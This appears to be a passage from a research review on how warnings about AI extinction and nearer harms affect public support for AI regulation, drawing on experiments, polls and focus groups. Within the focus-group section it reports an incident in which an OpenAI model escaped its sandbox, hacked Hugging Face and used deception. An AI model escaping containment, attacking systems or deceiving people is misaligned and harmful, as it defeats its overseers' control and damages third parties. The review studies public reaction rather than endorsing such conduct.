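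### Opponents and the passage of time

Political framing has larger effects in research that looks beyond climate. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on citizens' political attitudes and emotions (about half a standard deviation, by the usual convention). Effects were negligible on behaviour and small in the more realistic experiments, in which people encountered competing frames.

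Competition weakens a frame because it gives people another way to see the same policy. Someone who has heard only that a testing bill guards against catastrophe has few competing concerns to consider. Once an opponent says the bill would give China the lead in AI, that person has to weigh the two concerns, and may rely on existing values or their party's position. People also choose much of what they read and watch, so they may never see a message they would have resisted.

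Bernauer and McGrath think Americans have heard so many arguments about climate policy that they arrive at an experiment "pre-treated", and reading one more paragraph has little effect. They suggest that people who know little about the issue, or whose attitudes are weak or mixed, may be an exception.

A frame's effect should also weaken with time, because a message works partly by bringing a consideration to mind, and a week later people will be thinking about other things. If the first message has mostly faded when an opponent's message arrives, whoever speaks last before the vote has an advantage. Fear appeals about health show no obvious fading, however. In the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, effects measured more than two weeks later averaged 0.35 for messages that mentioned death and 0.46 for those that did not, compared with 0.16 and 0.34 on the same day. The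 delayed and same-day averages come from different experiments, so they can't show how long a given message's effect lasts. Health campaigners also seldom face an organised opponent.

Even a modest loss of a warning's effect could defeat a bill. In the earlier illustration, the moderate bill wins if the legislator's ideal is above 2.25. A warning that raised the ideal from 2 to 2.4 would therefore secure the legislator's vote if it were held that afternoon. If half the gain faded before the vote, or an opponent reversed it, the ideal would be 2.2 and the bill would fail, even though a survey taken straight after the warning would have recorded a success.

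### How far the results apply to AI extinction

Most people already accept that cancer kills, but extinction from AI has never happened, and many listeners can't picture how it would. Advocates can easily convey its severity, since no outcome is worse than everyone dying. They have more difficulty explaining susceptibility, meaning why it would happen to us, and perhaps soon. Health messages that stressed severity alone did not reliably change behaviour, which gives advocates some reason to spend a meeting explaining susceptibility rather than making the catastrophe more vivid.

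The unfamiliarity also makes it hard to know which part of the 63-country experiment to apply. If most people's belief in AI extinction is well below the 85.7 that Vlasceanu and colleagues found for climate change, then most of the audience falls in the range where gloomy material reduced support for policy, which would be a serious reason for caution about leading with extinction. But I would not expect someone at 40 on AI, who may never have thought about it, to react like someone at 40 on climate change, who has probably heard the case for decades and resisted it. The climate data cannot show how people new to the issue of AI extinction would react.

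Partisan attitudes are less settled on AI than on climate, which makes people easier to persuade about AI. By Bernauer and McGrath's reasoning, framing effects should be larger for AI than the near-zero effects they found for climate. But opponents of AI safety policy can also persuade people more easily, and an early message that makes AI safety sound like one party's cause could do lasting damage. Persuasion should also get harder as more people hear the arguments.

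Extinction warnings are probably weakest at giving the public something effective to do. People can't protect themselves from superintelligence the way they can get vaccinated against a disease. Health messages work better when they ask for one-time actions, which suggests that asking a voter to contact a legislator once is better than asking for years of activism. But the voter still has little reason to think that the call will save anyone. On Witte's account, people in this position turn to managing their fear, so the public might respond to extinction warnings by sharing them, worrying briefly and doing nothing else.

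A legislator can do much more about AI than a voter can, by sponsoring a bill, calling a hearing or casting one of a few hundred votes. If response efficacy matters as much as Bigsby and Albarracín found, frightening messages could work better on senators than on survey respondents, provided the advocate can explain how testing would catch a dangerous model before release. The experiments offer little direct evidence on this, because their participants were not much like US senators. About half of the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis included people aged 18 to 22, and on average 74% of participants were women.

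## Experiments on AI risk messages

Some researchers have tested messages about AI itself, which gives advocates better evidence than analogies with vaccines and carbon emissions. Most of these experiments measure how worried people are. A few also measure whether people think the government should regulate AI, which is closer to what an advocate for a testing bill needs to know.

### The charge that extinction talk distracts

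In June 2023, shortly after CAIS published its letter on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Loi and colleagues make a similar criticism. If this criticism is right, an advocate who opens with extinction takes support away from advocates who worry about bias or fraud, even when they all want the same audits.

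*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the charge into several claims about cause and effect. One version holds that extinction talk distracts people by increasing hype and investment in AI. For that to be true, hype must have grown, extinction talk must have caused the growth, and the hype must have drawn attention away from present harms. The paper questions each step, suggesting, for example, that ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, which then led more people to worry about extinction.

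A simpler claim is that people who hear about extinction care less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

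Participants then answered questions about various harms from AI. In the first experiment, they rated only whether AI was capable of causing each harm. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they instead asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the last experiment, they asked all three questions. The table shows how the answers of people who had read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

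| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

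The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not make immediate harms seem less likely. In February, they also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction (*P* = 0.051). A contrast effect could produce this result, since biased hiring software may look less serious next to human extinction. The larger June experiment did not replicate it. Its estimate of +0.11 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Unlike in May, everyone in the June experiment, including the control group, rated a full list of statements about existential risks, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Even if both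 results count equally, the average is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, much less than critics of extinction talk seem to have in mind.

Participants in the first two experiments also answered questions about a petition for responsible AI development, and those in the second answered questions about AI policies. The article's main text reports no results for either, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction makes people less willing to support a law against biased algorithms.

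### Committee time and grant money

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the research, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. A person can worry about both extinction and bias, but a committee with limited hearing time or a foundation with a fixed budget may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who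 argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

AI extinction risk suddenly became a news story in the spring of 2023, so that year offers a rough test of whether extinction warnings draw money and attention away from AI's present harms. Funders kept supporting work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Google searches for prominent critics of present harms mostly held steady or rose.

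The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is evidence for the opposite view. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the organisers said that bias and misinformation were better handled through existing international and national processes. They may have been right, but critics could fairly reply that those processes did not get the attention of a summit hosted by the prime minister.

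None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT had brought attention and money to everything related to AI, so the Algorithmic Justice League might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the 2023 figures could not have shown a slow change in their priorities.

Whether extinction warnings help both camps depends largely on whether the camps want the same bill. If both want independent audits, a hearing that the warnings help secure is useful to both. But if one wants tests for loss of control and the other wants limits on facial recognition, they compete for hearing time, however worried the public is about each issue.

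### Fear, hope and support for regulation

In a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger studied how the tone of an extinction warning affects support for policy. Some of the questions came from 2023 opinion polls. The results are useful but old by the standards of AI, since they describe reactions in the first year or two after ChatGPT's release, when most people had heard little about the subject.

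About 1,200 Americans took part. Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none. All three articles warned that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article described only the risks. The hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. After reading the fearful article, 9% of people called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group. Readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which may have limited its effect. This lower credibility could matter more to lobbyists than to survey researchers, because lobbyists have to keep returning to the same offices.

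Roniger then asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles, including the frightening one, increased support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that hope works better than fear. Such an agency is close to what the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would create at the Department of Energy, which makes this one of the few direct tests of whether a warning of catastrophe reduces support for a moderate proposal.

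People who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more, and so did people who thought regulation would be effective. The hopeful article seems to have benefited from the belief that regulation would be effective. Health research has similarly found that a frightening message is more persuasive when it says the remedy works. The link between support and perceived effectiveness is only a correlation, though, and people who already liked regulation would naturally say it was effective.

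The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of the pause. A frightening warning may therefore increase support for both a radical demand and a moderate proposal, while an account of what can be done may help the moderate proposal without increasing support for the radical one as much. A legislator who fears that audits would lead to a ban would probably prefer constituents who had read the hopeful article.

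Roniger wrote all three articles, one for each tone, so some other difference between them could have produced the results. Roniger also acknowledges that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The discussion of the results notes that Republicans already saw the risk as higher than others did, yet were less supportive of regulation. If that is typical, campaigners who try to frighten Republicans further are addressing the wrong obstacle.

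### Warnings about nearer harms

Roniger's articles were all about catastrophe, but an experiment with 3,165 Americans in May 2024 tested a warning mostly about more immediate harms. Everyone read a definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personal tutoring. The other covered the same areas but described errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write.

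On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21, perhaps because many of them already wanted the government to regulate AI. The positive article raised expectations by 0.40 but did not measurably weaken support for regulation, which is encouraging for advocates of regulation who face industry advertising.

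The negative article also reduced support for developing AI further by 0.67 points, about three times as much as it increased support for regulation. It made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before more AI applications are released, a standard that no company could meet. A few hundred words about surveillance and schools seem able to turn people against AI as a whole, even though advocates sometimes treat present harms as the moderate subject and extinction as the radical one. Because the article combined several harms, the experiment can't show which of them caused these effects.

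A separate online experiment dealt only with AI's effect on the environment. Bad news increased support for regulation, and good news reduced it. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference.

Very short warnings have less effect. Before ChatGPT existed, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such message and 59% of those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems. Pictures of menacing robots from films had no effect on opinion. When a single sentence has almost no effect, that may be more because it is short than because warnings of extinction don't change opinion.

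### Stories with a victim

Another way to make a danger persuasive is to describe one person it harms. In one experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim, and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem.

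All the stories increased concern, and those with an individual victim increased it slightly more (*p* = 0.016). Readers found these versions more vivid, which statistically accounted for almost all of the difference. The most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed.

That result is encouraging for advocates who use the bioweapons frame, although the weapon was chemical and the researchers measured concern without asking about any policy. The nerve agent story was also invented, whereas the others came from news reports, so a story can apparently raise concern about a danger that hasn't happened. But the topics differ in more than their victims, and readers may have responded to poisoning being deadlier than a deepfake.

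It is harder to tell this kind of story about extinction because it would kill everyone. A writer could still follow one family through the last week of an AI catastrophe, as novelists have done with nuclear war. The experiment did not include such a story, and adding detail would give sceptical readers more to disbelieve.

### Before-and-after surveys

Advocates often cite a simpler kind of evidence, in which an audience answers the same questions before and after hearing about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most detailed example for extinction, from a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the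 end.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one range, from 50% to 70%, so the 20-point rise overstates the change. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of 89) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

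The talk seems to have affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

This is weak evidence of how the same arguments would affect the public, because people who attend a talk with that title are unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people in the figures already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40% did. The talk raised agreement among the 89 people to 96%, an increase of two or three people. The figures also exclude half the audience. If that half had not changed their views, the average rise across the whole audience would have been about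 3 points instead of 6.

The survey also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of everything else about the evening. Some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to see, even though the poll was anonymous. Others may have wanted to show that they had learned something. The larger change among newcomers fits both persuasion and social pressure, since people with no settled view are the easiest to sway. A comparison group that spent the same hour at a talk arguing that the danger is exaggerated would have been very informative, as would a third survey a month later.

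Still, the event had one advantage over most online experiments because the audience heard objections as well as the warning, as a legislator likely would.

Smaller studies share the main weakness. *Paper Summary* describes research on extinction messages in the United States and the Netherlands that gave every participant the same material and compared their answers before and after. In a pilot reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 80% said afterwards that they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. That figure relies on people's own reports of changing their minds, which are easy to exaggerate when the researcher plainly hopes for a change.

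### Different dangers, the same policy

The advocate for the testing bill would most want an experiment that describes the same bill to everyone, varies only the reason given for it (extinction, bioweapons or present harms), and measures support. No such experiment from 2026 appears to have been published.

Several experiments come close. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" group that read about severe, large-scale risks, but the group was included to check whether a single reading session could shift opinion at all, and one group can't show which danger matters most. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments with 7,867 Americans that measured support for policies, but the messages were about bias. The report appeared in May 2026, more than three years after the experiments ended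 in March 2023. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) registers an experiment for June 2026 that measures support for AI regulation, alongside mostly economic outcomes such as expectations about work and views on redistribution. Another experiment, registered for the spring, planned to compare information about lost jobs, bias, privacy and global inequality, but not extinction or weapons. The British trial described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compared different AI harms but measured willingness to act.

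The most relevant evidence from 2026 on named policies comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of dial tests, in July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved to catastrophic risks, and ended with six policies, including safety tests by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" for emergencies and stronger export controls on chips.

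In the first round, people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which resembles what Bernauer and McGrath found for climate change. This result also suggests that mentioning catastrophe did little to reduce support, though comparing the groups could not show whether support would have been higher without it.

The first script used warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded speculative now seemed plausible.

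The invented nerve agent story, by contrast, worked without any real event behind it. People already know that chemical weapons exist and that some people would use them. They have much less reason to believe that software could slip out of its makers' control, so a real case gives them evidence that a vivid story may not. In the terms of fear-appeal research, the incident raises perceived susceptibility.

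The rounds are only loosely comparable, however, because Engagious made other changes to the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood. The summary does not include the number of participants. Focus groups are better at showing why people resist a message than at measuring how many would change their minds.

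Their reasons are still useful for drafting a bill. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, which goes further than anything in the script. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them. More talk of extinction would not address either group's concerns, but explaining how the tests would work might help with both.

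The missing experiment would not be hard to run. If about 70% of people support a testing bill, detecting a difference of four percentage points between two frames would take roughly 2,000 people per frame. Testing three frames and a control group would take about 8,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Adding a reply from the bill's opponents and asking the same people again a few weeks later would make the test more like what happens before a vote.

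## Message tests and polls on what people will act on

People who think AI may wipe out humanity often don't treat it as a top political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of those two issues.

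That leaves about 2% of voters who did both. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%, but even at 11%, most people who expected extinction didn't put AI in their top two.

Someone who expects AI to cause extinction may still not name it among their top two issues, because they think extinction is decades away or doubt that any candidate would prevent it. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, think the danger stays theoretical for people until AI affects their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending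 *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. If AI is similar, its low ranking now is a poor guide to how voters would rank it after an accident.

### The same fear at 27% and at 73%

The share of people who believe in the danger also depends on the question. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the share who expected the worst was about twice that in The Argument's poll. A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, reported in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), asked about concern and found a still higher share.

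| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to advance beyond human control | YouGov, October 2025 | 63% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, June 2026 | 27% |
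| AI is one of their two most important issues | The Argument, June 2026 | 6% |

A question about concern is the easiest to say yes to, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned without thinking it likely. The polls also differ in date and in whom they asked, so wording may not explain the whole gap. The September figure could partly reflect news from 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

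An advocate can accurately tell a legislator that most Americans fear for human survival, but a legislator thinking about re-election will care more about the 6%. The fear also doesn't stop people from using AI. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

### Willingness to act after different warnings

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which also studied Just Stop Oil's motorway protests, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to find out which warnings make people act, since telling a pollster about a fear takes no effort. It tested eleven arguments, including environmental damage, lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the Lab's article in Waging Nonviolence, reports that the environmental argument was most strongly linked to willingness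 to act, lost jobs ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives scores from the Lab's index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are easy to misread because the essay doesn't give the percentages or average ratings behind them. The score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab set the strongest argument at 100 and scaled the others to match.

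If zero on the index represents people who read no argument, and the environmental argument raised the share of people who signed a petition by 14 percentage points, a score of 14 would mean that extinction raised it by about 2. The score would be the same if the environmental argument raised it by only 1.4 points and extinction by 0.2, but a campaigner could ignore that difference. The index may also combine several outcomes, since the Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, included plans to measure stated intentions as well as steps such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. In that case, extinction might have scored 14 by coming last on most measures and slightly higher on others.

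Over a quarter of the trial's participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing one at the end of an online survey takes only a few seconds. The figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show which arguments produced the signatures. If each person read one argument, about 300 people read each, and two groups of that size could easily differ by 7 percentage points by chance. The trial could therefore detect a large gap between the environmental and extinction arguments, but the order of the arguments in the middle is much less certain.

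Anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety was. However, the Lab did not randomly assign people to be angry, and those who already resented technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign. If anger does lead to action, an extinction warning that describes a terrible accident may prompt less of it than one that describes companies knowingly taking the risk. Anger also varies with the news. Participants expressed much more anger about child safety in their written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was at its peak. A ranking from March 2026 might not hold after another scandal.

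The founder who wrote the essay thinks that people's behaviour outside the trial confirms the result. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But marching takes far more effort than signing a petition, and the Pennsylvanians had a better chance of success because they were trying to influence a single local decision about a building near their homes. A fairer comparison would use two petitions asking the same legislature to pass the same testing bill, one citing electricity and water and the other citing extinction.

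### Why extinction might not mobilise people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. Existential risk was also the weakest message in the British trial, but the argument about lost jobs did only moderately well there.

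The people who ran these tests have a stake in the results. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Social Change Lab planned to advise at least two large AI advocacy groups on their messages. The direction of any bias is hard to judge. Trippenbach and colleagues say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so their result goes against their own experience. But an organisation that advises campaigners would find a clear winner more useful than the finding that all the messages work about equally well.

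Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to explain why extinction messages did so badly. The first is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world, often by dismissing the message. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then triggers this defence. Research on fear appeals partly supports this idea. In the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, messages that mentioned death had smaller effects than messages that did not, but still had a positive effect on average.

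Another barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. Someone who sees it grow from 1 to 2 in the first year and expects the same increase each year will predict 11. Many extinction scenarios involve AI systems that speed up their own improvement, so listeners who expect steady growth will find the predicted timing absurd.

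Finally, people engage with information more easily, and remember it better, when they can relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect). Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most people can imagine losing a job, and any parent can imagine losing a child. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* replaces this barrier with the claim that extinction leaves no victim to rescue, which may also be true but is not what Trippenbach and colleagues argue.

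All three of these barriers would make extinction warnings do badly, so ranking messages can't show which of them matters, if any does. But they would affect other warnings differently. If the main problem is that people avoid thinking about death, a warning about a plague that kills billions should also do badly. If the problem is exponential growth, the plague warning should do better, because a plague needs only a weapon and someone willing to use it. If people need a link to their own experience, a campaigner might make the extinction message work by supplying one.

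Trippenbach and colleagues consider an apparent counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and affected public opinion and policy. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This defence is reasonable, but it also implies that the weakness of extinction messages is temporary, because a serious AI accident could give people a similar reference point.

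They also point to internet searches. Few people searched for "AI extinction", even after CAIS's letter on extinction and the British AI summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager. The timing suggests that a story about a child can draw attention to regulation in general. But people may be worried and want new laws without searching for "AI regulation".

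It is also unclear how fear of losing control of AI has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60% in various polls, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite research by the Seismic Foundation, so the disagreement probably comes from comparing different questions.

### The Hugging Face incident

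In summer 2026, Engagious ran focus groups that tested something close to the missing reference point. Its researchers had expected that campaigners would need to talk about current harms first, use the credibility this gave them to bring up catastrophe, and then turn to regulation. They had not expected that campaigners would also need a real incident.

The OpenAI model whose escape made catastrophe seem plausible in the second round had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models. The full extent of the incident became public between the two rounds. The break-in may have persuaded conservatives where the company heads' warnings had failed because it did not depend on anyone's word in the way the warnings did. A conservative who distrusts Sam Altman has little reason to believe him when he says his product is dangerous.

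The incident shows that a model can get out of a test and attack a real company, but not that a more capable one would kill everyone. Participants drew on films and television for the rest of the argument for extinction risk, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover look like fantasy, but here the references came up as people were taking the danger more seriously. The second script may have prompted the comparisons, because it acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood.

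The groups heard about catastrophe only after hearing about jobs, data centres and children, so their reactions can't show what happens when an advocate opens with extinction, even if the advocate tells the Hugging Face story. Their reactions are also weak evidence about whether people will act. Participants had already supported the six policies in the first round, before they heard the story, so it could do little to increase support. It might have made them care more about those policies, but dial ratings taken during a message don't measure whether someone would call a senator.

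Engagious also tested a message from the other side, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, and an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants didn't believe much of it, which is good news for advocates of AI testing. But a lobbyist trying to stop a particular bill would have better arguments, such as the worry about China that some conservative men had raised.

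### Majorities for moderate policies

Polls of the wider public also show strong support for moderate rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, recruited from online panels on 10 and 11 June. The survey often asked people to choose between two policies. The ban in the first three rows below would apply to AI more powerful than today's and last until research proved such systems safe.

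| Choice offered | Chose the stricter policy | Chose the milder policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| No local data centres, or data centres without AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the same ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. In a separate question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. That question offered no competing policy, and some respondents agree with almost any reasonable statement. Campaigners for a ban and campaigners for audits could therefore both cite this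 survey as evidence that the public is on their side.

The answers suggest that most people want something between a ban and nothing. They don't show a compromise effect, because no one was asked to choose among a ban, standards and nothing, and 78% supported standards even when a ban wasn't an option.

Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the institute's eight questions. The institute attributes the range to how it framed them, but the questions also described different proposals, and some asked people to choose between two policies while others asked only whether they supported one. The range therefore can't show how much wording alone matters. The most relevant comparison for the Hawley and Blumenthal bill is between mandatory safety testing before release, which 71% supported, and federal testing for national security, which 59% supported. Among Democrats, support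 was 72% for the first and 56% for the second, while among Republicans it was 72% and 65%. If the words "national security" caused the difference, they lowered support in both parties, and more among Democrats. But the two proposals may have differed in other ways, such as which models the government would test.

A majority of the British public (66%) also wanted tighter regulation of AI firms, according to a survey reported by Euronews (2026) in May.

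### If people already agree

So many people already favour testing that a frame may matter mainly because it changes how much they care. On this view, a message succeeds if it makes enough of them call a legislator or change their vote. It hardly matters that extinction is an unpopular reason for a bill, since voters like the bill anyway.

In the earlier illustration, the legislator's vote depends on both what constituents support and how salient the issue is to them. The legislator's own ideal is 2, the constituents' ideal is 3, and the moderate bill wins if the legislator votes as though the ideal were above 2.25. If the legislator takes a weighted average of the two ideals, the constituents' view needs a weight of more than 25%. A message that moved the constituents from 3 to 3.5 would help a little, by reducing the weight needed to about 17%. But if the legislator gives their view no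 weight because none of them will vote on the issue, the result will be the same however many of them agree.

Researchers disagree about how much public opinion affects American policy. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a charity communications specialist, cites Gilens and Page, who found in 2014 that economic elites dominate policy, and a review by Burstein, who found that public opinion does move policy, especially on more salient issues. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reconciles such findings by arguing that studies like Gilens and Page's, which covered nearly 1,800 policy questions over two decades, mostly describe issues that few voters were watching. That is possible, but some of the things that make an issue salient, such as a scandal or a split within an industry, also help a law pass regardless of public opinion.

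The founder offers two cases in which attention to a narrow harm led to broad rules. In Britain, the death of the teenager Molly Russell drew attention to harmful content on Instagram, and the Online Safety Act that followed covers much more than that. In California, the Cambridge Analytica scandal made data privacy an issue, and legislators then passed a privacy law within a week to keep a stricter version off the ballot. The California case is at least as good an example of bargaining pressure. The founder chose both cases because they ended in laws, so they can't show how often attention leads to nothing.

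Concern about an issue can also lead people to support a different policy from the one the advocate wants. Someone angry about a data centre's water use may demand that it be blocked, and a law requiring companies to test their models would not save any water. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that some of these people would compromise, because support for keeping data centres out fell by 19 points when the alternative came with AI guardrails. But those guardrails included job protections such as retraining as well as safety rules, so a bill that only required testing might win over fewer people. The founder concedes that the overlap between rules for nearer harms and rules for frontier AI is the least proven part of the argument.

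These tests may also underestimate extinction warnings, because they measure the average effect on a whole population. A few committed people can do much of a campaign's work. In The Argument's poll, the 2% of voters who expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues would amount to a few million Americans. If an extinction warning leaves most people unmoved but persuades one in a thousand to spend years on the subject, the average score for willingness to act will barely change. A group that needs volunteers could therefore reasonably choose a different message than a group that needs a million signatures on a petition.

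## Experiments on policymakers and surveys of their views

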